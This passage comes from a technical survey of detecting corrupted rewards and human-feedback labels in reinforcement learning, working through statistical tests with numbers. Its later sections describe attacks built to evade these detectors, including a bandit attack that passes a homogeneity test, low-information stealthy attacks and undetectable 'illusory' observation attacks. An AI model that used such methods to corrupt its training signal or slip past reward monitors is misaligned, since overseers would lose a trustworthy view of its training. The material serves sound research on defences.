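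This protection applies only to a specific target policy. A small amount of corruption might still make the learner perform badly or lead it to some other policy. The protection also depends on the features being right. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their method on more realistic tasks by first learning approximate linear features. They found that environments the program classed as robust were markedly harder to attack than those it classed as attackable, but they warn that the result for the learned features may not hold for the original environment.

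### Corrupted human comparisons

Some learners never receive numerical rewards. People compare two responses, or two sequences of actions, and the learner infers a reward function from their choices. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers sequence 1 to sequence 0 is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_0)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are their true rewards. With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss, and with a difference of 2 the better sequence wins 88 percent of the time. An occasional surprising choice is therefore normal, and a single reversed label proves nothing.

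*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) studies a fixed set of such comparisons. An adversary who sees all of them may change the labels and the descriptions of the sequences in up to a fraction ε of them. The learner assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features. It looks for the weights and the share $1-\varepsilon$ of the comparisons that fit each other best. To do this, it alternates between fitting the weights to the comparisons it has kept and keeping the comparisons that the new weights explain best. Two of the paper's three methods then consider a range of plausible reward functions and choose a policy that does well even under an unfavourable one.

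How well this works depends on *coverage*, meaning how much information the data contain about each feature and about the states that matter. Suppose only 1 percent of the comparisons involve responses that differ in politeness. An adversary who controls 1 percent of the data can then replace all the evidence about politeness, while controlling only a small part of the evidence about anything else. The learner can't ask for more comparisons to replace the lost evidence.

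The table gives the guaranteed order of the policy's loss in each of Mandal and colleagues' three settings. It omits constants and factors that depend on sequence length and the number of features, all of which can be large.

| Coverage of the data | Order of the loss | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in the space of features | $\varepsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$ | 0.09 | 0.002 |
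| Bounded generalized coverage ratio, a weaker condition | $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low relative condition number, also weaker | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.1 |

For very small ε, the loss in the top row is nearly proportional to ε. At 1 percent corruption, it is hardly better than $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so full coverage improves the rate noticeably only when corruption is rarer than that.

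*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several agents with different preferences. The aim is now an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. With full coverage, the remaining incentive to deviate is again nearly proportional to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and single-agent deviations from it, the incentive is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Computing these solutions is intractable in general. For a looser kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions, Nika and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate and has a running time only somewhat worse than polynomial.

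A learner that collects comparisons as it goes faces a budget again. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider T episodes with one comparison each, in which an adversary sees each honest label and may reverse up to C of them. The learner wants to do well in its worst episodes, so its objective is the average reward in the worst share ρ of outcomes. When the learner knows how its actions change the state, the regret is of order

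$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{T}{\rho}} + \frac{dC}{\kappa\rho},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and κ measures how strongly people's choices respond to differences in reward. If the learner cares about the worst 5 percent of outcomes instead of the average, the ordinary learning cost rises by a factor of about 4.5, but the cost of corruption rises by a factor of 20. False labels can do this much damage because their effect may fall entirely on the few outcomes that count.

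Ni and Lai limit the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve features the learner knows little about, where one false label would change the estimate most. The learner sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't influence it through that label. As with the linear bandits, the algorithm must be given an upper bound on C in advance. It also gets only one label for each episode, so it can't check a suspicious label by asking for another.

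## Detecting corruption when honest rewards are well understood

The learners in the previous section try to do well whether or not their rewards are corrupt. Detecting corruption requires something to compare the rewards with. A stream of passes and failures provides no evidence about corruption when the honest pass rate could be anything, but it does if the designers know that rate, for example because they have run the same model on the same kind of prompt with a verifier they trust.

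### A known pass rate

Suppose an honest verifier accepts 50 percent of a model's answers, and a fault forces a random 1 percent of the rewards to be passes. Half of those would have been passes anyway, so the pass rate rises only to 0.505. The best test raises the alarm when the observed rate is above 0.5025, halfway between the two. Over $n$ rewards, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt n$. To have 5 percent false alarms and 5 percent misses, the cut-off must lie 1.645 standard deviations from each rate:

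$$1.645\cdot\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n} = 0.0025, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \approx 108{,}000 .$$

The number of rewards the test needs grows as one over the square of the corrupted fraction. If the fault affects 0.1 percent of rewards, the test needs almost 11 million rewards.

This calculation assumes that the honest rate is exactly 0.5. Suppose the new prompts are slightly easier than the ones used for calibration, and the honest rate is 0.505. The same test then raises the alarm 95 percent of the time even without corruption, and more data makes a false alarm more likely. The designers therefore have to know the honest rate to well within 0.005. If they estimate it from trusted rewards and collect equal numbers of trusted and untrusted ones, they need about 216,000 of each. They also have to hold the model and the mix of prompts fixed, since training is supposed to change the pass rate.

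Even when the distribution of honest rewards is known exactly, a test can detect only corruption that changes it. Suppose the honest pass rate is 0.5. If a broken verifier decides 40 percent of the rewards by a fair coin toss, the pass rate stays at 0.5, and no test of that rate can detect the fault. The rate also stays the same if 1 percent of the rewards are forced to pass and another 1 percent are forced to fail.

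### How much corruption there is

If honest rewards are known to pass half the time, an observed pass rate of 0.505 shows that some rewards are corrupted, but not how many. Forcing 1 percent of the rewards to pass could produce this rate. So could a biased coin that decides 2 percent of the rewards and passes three quarters of those, since 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.505. The coin could also decide every reward and pass 50.5 percent of them.

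Statisticians call this problem *mixture proportion estimation*. The observed distribution $F$ is a mixture of the honest distribution $H$, which the analyst knows or can sample from, and a corrupt distribution $G$, about which the analyst knows nothing:

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)H + \varepsilon G .$$

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, point out that ε has no unique value here, because one can always move some honest observations into the corrupt part and describe the same data with a larger ε. What the data do determine is the smallest ε that could explain them. In any set $S$ of possible rewards, the honest part alone contributes $(1-\varepsilon)H(S)$ to the observed share $F(S)$. Hence $1-\varepsilon$ can be at most $F(S)/H(S)$, and the smallest possible corrupted fraction is

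$$\varepsilon^* = 1 - \inf_S \frac{F(S)}{H(S)} .$$

At a pass rate of 0.505, the ratio is 1.01 for passes and 0.99 for failures, so $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.01. If $\gamma$ is the largest weight the honest distribution can have when $G$ is written as a mixture, then $\varepsilon^* = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)$. The biased coin behaves like an honest verifier half the time and like one that always passes the other half, so $\gamma$ is one half and $\varepsilon^*$ is half the true fraction $\varepsilon$.

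The formula gives the true fraction only if $\gamma$ is zero, in which case Blanchard and colleagues call $G$ a *proper novelty distribution*. When rewards are passes or failures, this means the corrupted rewards are all passes or all failures. The analyst has to learn this from another source, because the forced passes and the biased coin produce the same record. *Estimation of a Two-component Mixture Model with Applications to Multiple Testing* (2012) also redefines the quantity being estimated as the smallest proportion, for discrete as well as continuous data.

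In practice the analyst has only samples, rather than the full distributions. Blanchard and colleagues consider rules that flag some of the rewards. If a rule flags a share $h$ of honest rewards and a share $f$ of observed rewards, the corrupted fraction is at least $(f-h)/(1-h)$, because a rule can flag at most all of the corrupted rewards. If 50 percent of honest rewards and 50.5 percent of observed rewards are passes, flagging every pass gives a lower bound of (0.505 − 0.5)/0.5, or 1 percent. With 108,000 rewards and an exactly known honest pass rate, allowing for sampling error at 95 percent confidence reduces this bound to about 0.5 percent. For rewards with more possible values, the method searches a family of rules for the highest bound and uses a wider margin for sampling error to account for the search. A bound above zero shows, at the chosen confidence level, that the record contains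 corruption. As the samples and the family of rules grow, the bound converges to $\varepsilon^*$.

There is no comparable upper bound on ε. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a broken scorer returns random numbers from the same range but never one between 0.7000000 and 0.7000001. This is a proper novelty distribution, since honest scores sometimes fall in that gap. But a million honest scores would include only 0.1 such scores on average, so a record in which every score is random looks honest. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no upper limit below 100 percent can be valid for all distributions, and no estimator can guarantee a given accuracy at a given sample size. Their proof doesn't apply when rewards have finitely many possible values, so a pass/fail record can yield an upper limit on ε if the analyst can justify assuming a proper novelty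 distribution.

That assumption often fails. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a gamma-ray detector. Physicists know the energy spectrum of caesium-137 and want to estimate what share of the detected particles came from it, but the background radiation covers all the same energies. The standard formula then counts some of the background as caesium. If honest rewards took the place of the caesium, the formula would count some of the corruption as coming from the honest verifier.

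Zhu and colleagues show that a little knowledge about part of the data is enough to correct the error. For any one reward value $x$ that honest rewards can take,

$$1-\varepsilon = P(\text{honest}\mid x)\,\frac{F(x)}{H(x)} .$$

If engineers trace a sample of the failures and find that the biased coin produced 1 in 99 of them, the honest share is 98/99 × 0.99 = 0.98, which is correct. They don't need to trace any passes. If they can only establish an upper limit on the honest share of the failures, the estimate may still be off, but no worse than the uncorrected one.

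### A few corrupted rewards among a million

Suppose honest rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fault shifts 250 rewards in a million upwards by 2. The fault is too small for a test of the average to detect, because it adds only 500 to the total, which varies by about 1,000 by chance. The corrupted rewards also don't stand out individually, since a few dozen honest rewards in a million exceed 4 anyway. But there may still be slightly more high rewards than honest rewards alone would produce.

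*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) takes its method from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5 percent level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself significant. Here the number is 0.43 standard deviations below what chance would produce, whereas a real effect should put it at least 2 above.

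*Higher criticism* does this at every level of significance at once. For each reward $X_i$, one computes the p-value $p_i$, which is the probability that an honest reward would be at least as high. One then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. If all the rewards are honest, about a share $p_{(i)}$ of them should have a p-value no larger than the $i$-th smallest, while the actual share is $i/n$. The difference, in standard deviations, is

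$$HC_i = \sqrt n\,\frac{i/n - p_{(i)}}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\,(1-p_{(i)})}} ,$$

and the test statistic is the largest of these scores over the smaller half of the p-values. Since a single tiny p-value can produce a huge score by chance, Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below $1/n$. In Donoho and Jin (2015), *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulations put the cut-off for 5 percent false alarms at 3.17 for a thousand observations and 3.30 for 125,000.

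Donoho and Jin's 2004 simulation had a million observations, 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04. About 32 honest observations in a million exceed 4, give or take 6, and the shifted ones add about 25, for a score of 4.4. The evidence is weaker closer to the shift itself. Above 2, the shifted observations add about 500 to about 22,750 honest ones, for a score of only 3.3. Donoho and Jin show that for small shifts the best place to look is about twice the shift, where both kinds of observation are rare but the shifted ones are relatively more common.

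With the same numbers, detecting corruption does not reveal which observations are corrupt. Fewer than half of the roughly 57 observations above 4 are corrupt, and the other 975 corrupted observations are mixed in with the honest ones below 4.

In the general theory, $n^{1-\beta}$ rewards are corrupted and the shift is $\sqrt{2r\log n}$, so a larger β means rarer corruption. If β is below 1/2, more than $\sqrt n$ rewards are corrupted and the average can reveal them. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, Yuri Ingster, and later Jin independently, proved that detection is possible if $r > \beta - 1/2$ and impossible if $r$ is smaller. Impossible here means that the false positive and false negative probabilities of every test add up to nearly 1 for large $n$. For β above 3/4, the boundary is $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$, and a test that uses only the highest reward works as well as any other. Higher criticism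 succeeds everywhere above the boundary and does not require β or $r$ as inputs.

The table gives the thresholds for a million rewards, of which about 251 are corrupted (β = 0.6). The conditions for identifying individual corrupted rewards come from *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, and *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) gives the same conditions.

| Goal | Condition | Shift, in standard deviations |
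|---|---|---|
| Detect that some rewards are corrupt | $r > \beta - \tfrac12$ | 1.7 |
| Pick out most of the corrupted rewards | $r > \beta$ | 4.1 |
| Pick out all of them without error | $r > (1+\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ | 8.6 |

The larger shifts come from the need for a cut-off that separates corrupted rewards from honest ones. To pick out most of the 251 corrupted rewards, the analyst needs a cut-off that most of them exceed but far fewer than 251 honest rewards do. A cut-off of 4.1 lets through about 21 honest rewards in a million. To pick out all the corrupted rewards, the cut-off must lie above the highest honest reward, predicted to be about 5.3, and below the lowest corrupted one, which is about 3.3 below the corrupted average. That average must therefore be at least about 8.6.

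These thresholds apply as $n$ grows without limit, and a million rewards are too few to detect corruption at the lowest one. With a shift of 1.7, about 11 of the 251 corrupted rewards land above 3.4, along with 337 honest ones, and the honest count typically varies by 18 by chance. A shift of 3 would be easy to detect because it puts 40 corrupted rewards above 4, where 32 honest ones are expected. Donoho and Jin warn that detection close to the boundary can require enormous samples.

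Higher criticism can be applied to the number of passes per prompt, but not to individual passes and failures, which have no tails. Suppose a model answers each of a million prompts 100 times, and an honest verifier would pass half of the answers to each. The number of passes per prompt then has a standard deviation of 5. If 251 prompts have a faulty test, the thresholds correspond to roughly 8, 20 and 43 extra passes on each of those prompts. With 43 extra passes, the pass rate is 93 percent instead of the expected 50.

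The baseline matters even more here than for a simple pass rate, because the evidence is in the tail. If honest rewards have a standard deviation of 1.05 where the analyst assumes 1, about 70 in a million exceed 4, instead of 32. This excess is larger than the one produced by the 1,000 corrupted observations in the simulation. Donoho and Jin had this problem with data on gene activity in leukaemia patients, where the measured scores did not follow the theoretical curve. They rescaled the scores to have the right mean and spread, and higher criticism then gave 6.1. Under the bell curve, chance would produce a value that high about once in 20,000 cases. When they instead built a baseline by randomly shuffling the data, the figure was about once in 100.

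### Rewards made of many scores

Some rewards consist of many numbers, such as a judging model's marks for each item on a long rubric. Canonne and colleagues study a test for such data, where each observation is a list of $d$ scores and honest scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The tester must decide whether the means of the honest scores are all zero, as in the baseline, or whether the list of means has moved by a distance of at least α in some unknown direction. Up to a fraction ε of the observations may be corrupt. The test is therefore for a change in the honest scores, which corruption makes harder to detect.

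Without corruption, the tester can add up all the lists and measure the length of the total. If the means have moved, the small shifts accumulate while the noise partly cancels. This takes on the order of $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$ observations, far fewer than the $d/\alpha^2$ needed to estimate where the means are. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, these are 10,000 and a million. But at the smaller sample size, a single corrupted observation can mislead the test, even if the tester has thrown out all observations of abnormal length.

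Corruption can increase the number of observations required. Against an adaptive adversary, Canonne and colleagues give this number as on the order of $\sqrt d/\alpha^2$ or $d\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$, whichever is larger. With an ε of 0.02, this comes to 40,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Against an oblivious adversary, $d\varepsilon^3/\alpha^4$ provably replaces $d\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$, which lowers 40,000 to 800 in the example. But the number of observations must also be at least on the order of the smaller of $(d\varepsilon/\alpha^4)^{2/3}$ and $d\varepsilon/\alpha^2$. These are about 16,000 and 20,000 here, so the tester needs about 16,000 observations. For both kinds of adversary, ε has to be somewhat smaller than α, since otherwise the adversary can hide the change completely.

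The adaptive adversary does more harm because it can see the direction of the honest total. It can then choose corrupted lists that each look ordinary but all lean slightly in that direction, which lengthens the total, or in the opposite direction, which shortens it. The tester can reject any set of observations that leans more than honest data would by chance, but within that limit the adversary can still change the squared length by about $\varepsilon n^{3/2}\sqrt d$. A real shift changes it by $\alpha^2n^2$, which is larger only when $n$ exceeds $d\varepsilon^2/\alpha^4$. This threshold is the 40,000.

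An oblivious adversary has to choose a direction without seeing the honest observations, and in 10,000 dimensions that direction is almost at right angles to the honest total. It can still plant observations that point against the shift it wants to conceal. But then 2 percent of the observations have to cancel the effect of the other 98 percent, so they lie unusually far out in that direction, and the tester can detect them by also measuring the spread. Canonne and colleagues conclude that keeping training data secret may be a partial defence against poisoning.

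This reduction in observations may not be achievable in practice. Before adding anything up, the tester has to remove groups of corrupted lists that are jointly abnormal. If it uses all the data to decide what to remove, the honest lists that remain depend on the corrupted ones, and the advantage of secrecy is lost. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data in half, finding the removal rule on one half and applying it to the other. However, finding the rule requires a search that no known method can do in reasonable time. They also give a fast algorithm that needs about 40,000 observations and works against either adversary. They prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those based on low-degree polynomials of the data, cannot succeed with fewer, even under Huber contamination.

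Secrecy does not help with a single score. With $d = 1$ and ε below α, both formulas reduce to $1/\alpha^2$, the number needed without corruption.

### Honest verifier or known fault

Designers sometimes know how rewards would be distributed under a particular fault, as well as how honest rewards are distributed. For instance, they may suspect that a server is running last month's version of the verifier, whose behaviour they have recorded. They then have to decide which of two known distributions, $p$ or $q$, the rewards come from, when a fraction ε of the rewards also has unrelated corruption.

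Without that corruption, the best test multiplies the likelihood ratios $q(x)/p(x)$ of all the observations and compares the product with a threshold. A single extreme reward can ruin this test. If the two distributions are bell curves centred on 0 and 1, each with standard deviation 1, a reward of 1,000 adds 999.5 to the logarithm of the product, which outweighs hundreds of ordinary rewards. Huber showed in 1965 that the best remedy is to clip each ratio, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range. The limits depend on $p$, $q$ and ε.

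For 60 years it was unclear how many observations the clipped test needs. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) shows that the number can be very sensitive to ε. Corruption raises it by at most a constant factor while ε is below about the squared Hellinger distance between $p$ and $q$. This distance measures how different $p$ and $q$ are, and its inverse is roughly the number of observations needed with clean data. Above that level, a very small increase in ε can multiply the required number by a power of its previous value.

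The pass/fail example illustrates how corruption can increase the number of rewards a test needs. Suppose the designers want to tell an honest rate of 0.5 from the faulty 0.505, while a corrupter controls a further fraction ε of the rewards under Huber contamination and tries to prevent this. The corrupter pushes the lower rate up and the higher rate down, so the gap shrinks from 0.005 to about $0.005 - \varepsilon$. At an ε of 0.0025, the test needs about 440,000 rewards, compared with 108,000 without the corrupter. At 0.0045 it needs 12 million, at 0.0049 about 475 million, and just below 0.005 the two cases become indistinguishable. In this example the number rises sharply only near the point where testing becomes impossible, but Vallinayagam and colleagues construct distributions on just three outcomes for which it can jump well before that.

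Overestimating ε to be cautious can therefore greatly weaken a test, but underestimating it can be worse. For some pairs of distributions, a clipped test designed for a corrupted fraction slightly below the real one fails completely, and the sum of its error probabilities approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. Kamath notes that when estimating a mean, it usually matters little whether the algorithm knows ε.

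Hiding the honest rewards from the adversary helps the tester very little in this setting. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that an adaptive adversary who corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the observations is, up to constant factors in the sample size, no stronger than an oblivious one who corrupts a fraction $1.01\varepsilon$. The result for long lists of scores differs because there the tester doesn't know in which direction the means may have moved, and an adaptive adversary can exploit the chance direction of the honest total. A tester who knows both $p$ and $q$ can reduce each observation to a single number, its likelihood ratio, which leaves no unknown direction to exploit. But a 1 percent change in $\varepsilon$ can change the required sample size many times over, so the two adversaries may still require very different amounts of data at the same $\varepsilon$.

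## Detecting corruption from inconsistencies in the reward record

The tests in the previous section compare rewards with a known honest distribution. Designers often don't have one, but they may still know that honest rewards are regular in some way. For example, an action's average reward should stay the same over time, or similar states should have similar rewards. A test can then check whether different parts of the record are consistent with each other. It misses any corruption that follows the same pattern, and it raises a false alarm when honest rewards don't follow the pattern the designer assumed.

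### Constancy over time

In a bandit, each arm's honest rewards come from the same distribution throughout the run. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, build a *homogeneity test* on this fact. After $n$ pulls of an arm, the learner takes the average of that arm's rewards so far and puts an interval around it that extends

$$\beta(n) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\!\left(\frac{N n^2}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)}$$

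in each direction. Here σ measures the noise in the rewards, $N$ is the number of arms and δ is the false-alarm probability that the learner accepts. If all rewards are honest, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every interval computed during the run contains the true average of its arm. All the intervals for one arm must then share a point. The learner raises the alarm as soon as some arm's intervals have no point in common.

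Suppose there are ten arms, σ is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Then β is 0.36 after one pull and 0.056 after 100. If an arm's first reward is 0.9, its first interval runs from 0.54 to 1.26. If the average after 100 pulls is 0.4, the interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.46. The two intervals don't overlap, so the learner raises the alarm without knowing the arm's true mean reward.

Earlier attacks on bandits tend to leave this kind of trace. To make the learner pull a target arm almost all the time, the attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms until the target looks best. Wang and colleagues analyse two standard learners. UCB1 picks the arm with the highest average so far plus a bonus for rarely tried arms, while ε-greedy picks the arm with the highest average except for occasional random choices. To avoid triggering the test, the attacker must keep the average of the first arm pulled from falling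 below $r_1 - \beta(1) - \beta(n)$, where $r_1$ is the first reward of the run. If $r_1$ is 0.9, this limit approaches 0.54 as pulls accumulate. If the target arm pays 0.4, the first arm keeps looking better and the learner keeps returning to it. If $r_1$ is 0.7, the limit approaches 0.34, and the attacker can make the first arm look worse than the target without triggering the test.

The guarantee therefore holds only if $r_1$ exceeds the target's true average by more than β(1), and whether it does depends partly on luck. The guarantee offers little protection when the target is almost as good as the first arm. In simulations with 10 and 30 arms, the test detected a well-known attack from 2018 with high probability.

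The same paper then constructs an attack that the test misses. When the learner first pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker chooses a fixed amount to subtract from every later reward of that arm. All the arm's averages shift equally, so its intervals overlap whenever they would have without the attack. The attacker leaves the first reward of the run unchanged, uses it to decide how far to lower the other arms, and then keeps the first arm's average just within the test's tolerance. When $r_1$ is low enough, this succeeds with high probability, and the total corruption grows only as log T. An attacker who knew the true averages in advance could also lower the first arm by a constant amount, and then $r_1$ would offer no protection.

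The homogeneity test misses faults that are constant from the start, such as the short-circuited sensor in the shower or a weak test suite, even when no attacker is involved.

### Changes in a record with scattered corruption

Some records always contain a few false rewards, and engineers want to know whether something else changed at a particular moment, such as when they updated the verifier. *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection* (Li and Yu, 2021) studies this problem under Huber contamination in which the distribution of false values may differ at every time step. Such corruption can make it look as though a change happened when none did, or hide a real one.

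Suppose ε is 0.1 and the honest pass rate is 0.50 throughout. If the false rewards switch from all failures to all passes, the observed rate jumps from 0.45 to 0.55. If the honest rate instead rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the observed rate can stay at 0.55 the whole time, provided the false rewards are all passes before the change and 55 percent passes after it. Only an observed jump of more than ε proves that the honest rate changed.

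Li and Yu demonstrate both effects with four years of daily air-pollution readings from Beijing. After they planted false values, an existing robust method reported a spurious change in January 2020 and missed the two changes it had found in the original data. Their own method found the same two changes in both versions. They also prove a limit. If honest values have standard deviation σ, no method can reliably locate changes smaller than the order of

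$$\sigma\sqrt{\max\{\varepsilon,\ \log(n)/L\}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the record and $L$ the shortest stretch between changes. Longer stretches help only until the second term falls below ε. What remains is σ√ε, the error floor for a single mean, because finding a change means comparing two means that are each uncertain by that much.

The detector in *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (Bhatt, Fang and Li, 2022) makes this comparison directly. It slides two adjacent windows along the record, computes a robust mean in each, and reports a change where the difference peaks above a threshold. The threshold is proportional to √ε and doesn't shrink as the record grows. In simulations with 1,500 observations, two changes and 120-observation windows, the detector's average error in locating the changes was at most 3 observations at 5 percent contamination. At 40 percent, it was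 between 18 and 44 observations, depending on how the false values were distributed. The detector's guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who sees the whole record and deliberately hides the changes.

Engineers want an alarm while training is still running. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum delay between a change in the rewards and its detection. As an example, assume that 10,000 rewards precede the change, each reward has a 1 percent chance of being false (ε = 0.01), the noise has bell-shaped tails and a standard deviation of 1, and the engineers accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Ignoring constants, a jump of 0.1 then takes about 1,200 rewards to detect, and a jump of 1 takes about 12. Jumps below about 0.02 may never be detectable. Above about 2, the delay stays near 3 rewards however large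 the jump is, because one or two extreme rewards in a row could be ordinary false ones, while three in a row have a probability of only one in a million.

A change is also harder to detect if it comes early, because the detector has fewer earlier rewards to compare the later ones with. With only 100 rewards before the change, the smallest detectable jump is of order 0.1. Corruption that starts with the first reward produces no change to detect.

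Robust change detection has a further drawback, which is that it is designed to ignore false rewards up to a fraction ε. If a bug starts corrupting 1 percent of the rewards halfway through a run, a detector that allows for 5 percent should not raise an alarm. The method can find a fault that affects a large share of rewards, but a small one has to be found in some other way.

### Smoothness across states

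A single false reading may stand out from the readings of neighbouring states even if it never changes over time. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, use this to identify corrupt states in the model of Everitt and colleagues. The designers supply a distance $d(x,y)$ between states, and assume that true rewards never differ by more than the distance:

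$$|\dot r(x) - \dot r(y)| \le d(x,y) \quad\text{for all states } x \text{ and } y.$$

Two states *conflict* if their observed rewards differ by more than the distance between them. Two honest states never conflict, so at least one state in every conflicting pair is corrupt. To tell which one, Mancuso and colleagues need another assumption: every corrupt state must conflict with more honest states than any honest state conflicts with states of either kind. They call such corruption *spiky*. (They also allow a version that adds up the sizes of the conflicts instead of counting them.)

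The algorithm sorts all states by number of conflicts, highest first, and goes down the list, marking a state as corrupt if it conflicts with any state not yet marked. It stops at the first state without such a conflict. Under the assumptions above, it marks all the corrupt states and no others.

One of the test environments is a five-by-five grid. The goal, in one corner, has a reward of 10, and the reward falls by 1 with each ring of cells around it, down to 6. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 11. Distance is the number of steps between cells. Each corrupted corner conflicts with eight uncorrupted cells, while an uncorrupted cell can conflict with at most the two corrupted corners. The algorithm therefore marks the two corrupted corners first, finds no conflicts among the remaining cells and stops.

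The neighbours of a corrupt state also limit what its true reward can be. A cell with reward 7 is one step from a false corner, so the corner's true reward must be at least 6. A cell with reward 6 is also one step away, so the corner's true reward can be at most 7. If a learner finds the best policy using the upper limit for every corrupt state, its expected regret is at most the sum of the gaps between the two limits over the states it visits. Here that is 1 for each step spent in a false corner. In other environments the bound can be as large as the difference between the best and worst possible totals, as Mancuso and colleagues acknowledge. They have a stronger result for environments where some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states. There, a learner that uses the lower limits instead finds a policy with no regret.

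In the experiments, a standard learner that treated its readings as true rewards went to a false corner and earned an average true reward of 48, compared with 64 for the best policy. With the algorithm, the learner reached 64 after 57,000 episodes, compared with about 31,000 for a learner given the true rewards. In a second grid, the best route passed through corrupt cells, so the result about avoiding them didn't apply. The learner still reached 64, but took about twice as many episodes as with true rewards.

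The method fails when true rewards change abruptly between neighbouring cells. If the goal is worth 100 and every other cell is worth 0, the goal conflicts with its neighbours and each neighbour conflicts only with the goal, so the algorithm marks the goal as corrupt. The learner then replaces the goal's reward with a lower bound inferred from the surrounding cells and has no reason to go there. Rewards for programs are often this abrupt, because one wrong character can make a passing program fail. Designers can avoid the mistake by declaring the goal to be far from its neighbours, but then a false reading of 100 in that cell would cause no conflict either.

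Checking for inconsistencies also misses smooth corruption. If a sensor reads gradually higher as the robot approaches a heater, the readings in nearby cells need not conflict. The mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues are an extreme example, since $1-\dot r$ is exactly as smooth as $\dot r$. Assuming that corruption is spiky rules these worlds out, but the readings aren't enough to confirm that assumption.

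### Stealth as a limit on information

An attacker may not need to escape detection for ever if it can do enough damage first. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, make this trade-off precise for an attacker who secretly replaces a controller's actions. The controller sees only which states follow. Let $P(s,a)$ be the normal distribution of the next state and $P^\phi(s,a)$ its distribution under the attack φ. The *information rate* of the attack is

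$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P^\phi(s,a),\,P(s,a)\big)\big],$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence per step, averaged over the states and actions that occur under the attack. They call an attack *ε-stealthy* if $I \le \varepsilon$, where ε now limits information and has nothing to do with the corrupted fraction.

The definition is based on a classical result about detection delay. If a detector raises a false alarm no more than once in $M$ steps on average, its worst-case expected delay is at least about $\log M / I$ when $M$ is large. The CUSUM method achieves this bound. At each step, it takes the ratio of the new observation's probability under the attack to its probability without the attack, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running sum. It resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold.

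The same definition can include random rewards. Suppose the pass rate is normally 0.50 and the designers accept one false alarm per million rewards. An attack that raises the rate to 0.60 has an information rate of about 0.02, so CUSUM needs about 690 rewards to detect it. An attack that raises the rate only to 0.51 has an information rate of about 0.0002, and detecting it takes about 69,000 rewards. The smaller shift adds a tenth as many false passes per reward but goes undetected for a hundred times as long, so it adds about 690 false passes before detection, compared with about 69 for the larger one.

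An attack that keeps each change small can still be easy to detect if those changes are unusual for the system. Russo and Proutiere simulated a warehouse that restocks under uncertain demand. They compared an attack that limited the size of each change with one that limited the information rate, using settings at which both did similar damage. The attack that limited the information rate took roughly three times as long to detect.

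Some attacks on what a learner observes have an information rate of exactly zero. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees the state, chooses an action and gets a reward that depends on both. An attacker who always shows the wrong state cuts the victim's expected reward from 1 to 0, but also swaps how often the two states appear. If the attacker shows the wrong state every time in the rarer state and half the time in the more common one, both appear exactly as often as before. The attack is then undetectable, but the victim still gets an average reward of 1/6.

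An attacker who can change only rewards has less freedom. If the corrupted rewards have the same distribution as honest ones after every possible history, then the learner's choices also have the same distribution as in an honest run, and its expected true reward is unchanged. Harmful reward corruption must therefore change the distribution of the full record. It can go undetected for long only if the monitor lacks an accurate model of an honest record, or if it uses a coarser summary of the record than the learner does, such as the overall pass rate.

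### When progress looks like corruption

All these tests compare rewards for the same thing, either one arm at different times or fixed states on a map. Language model training has no such fixed comparison, because every update changes the responses that the verifier scores, and the pass rate is supposed to rise.

Suppose it rises from 40 to 60 percent. The verifier made no mistakes at the start, when the model answered 40 percent of its prompts correctly. If $p$ is the model's true accuracy at the end and $q$ the share of its wrong answers that the verifier accepts, all we know is that

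$$p + (1-p)\,q = 0.6 .$$

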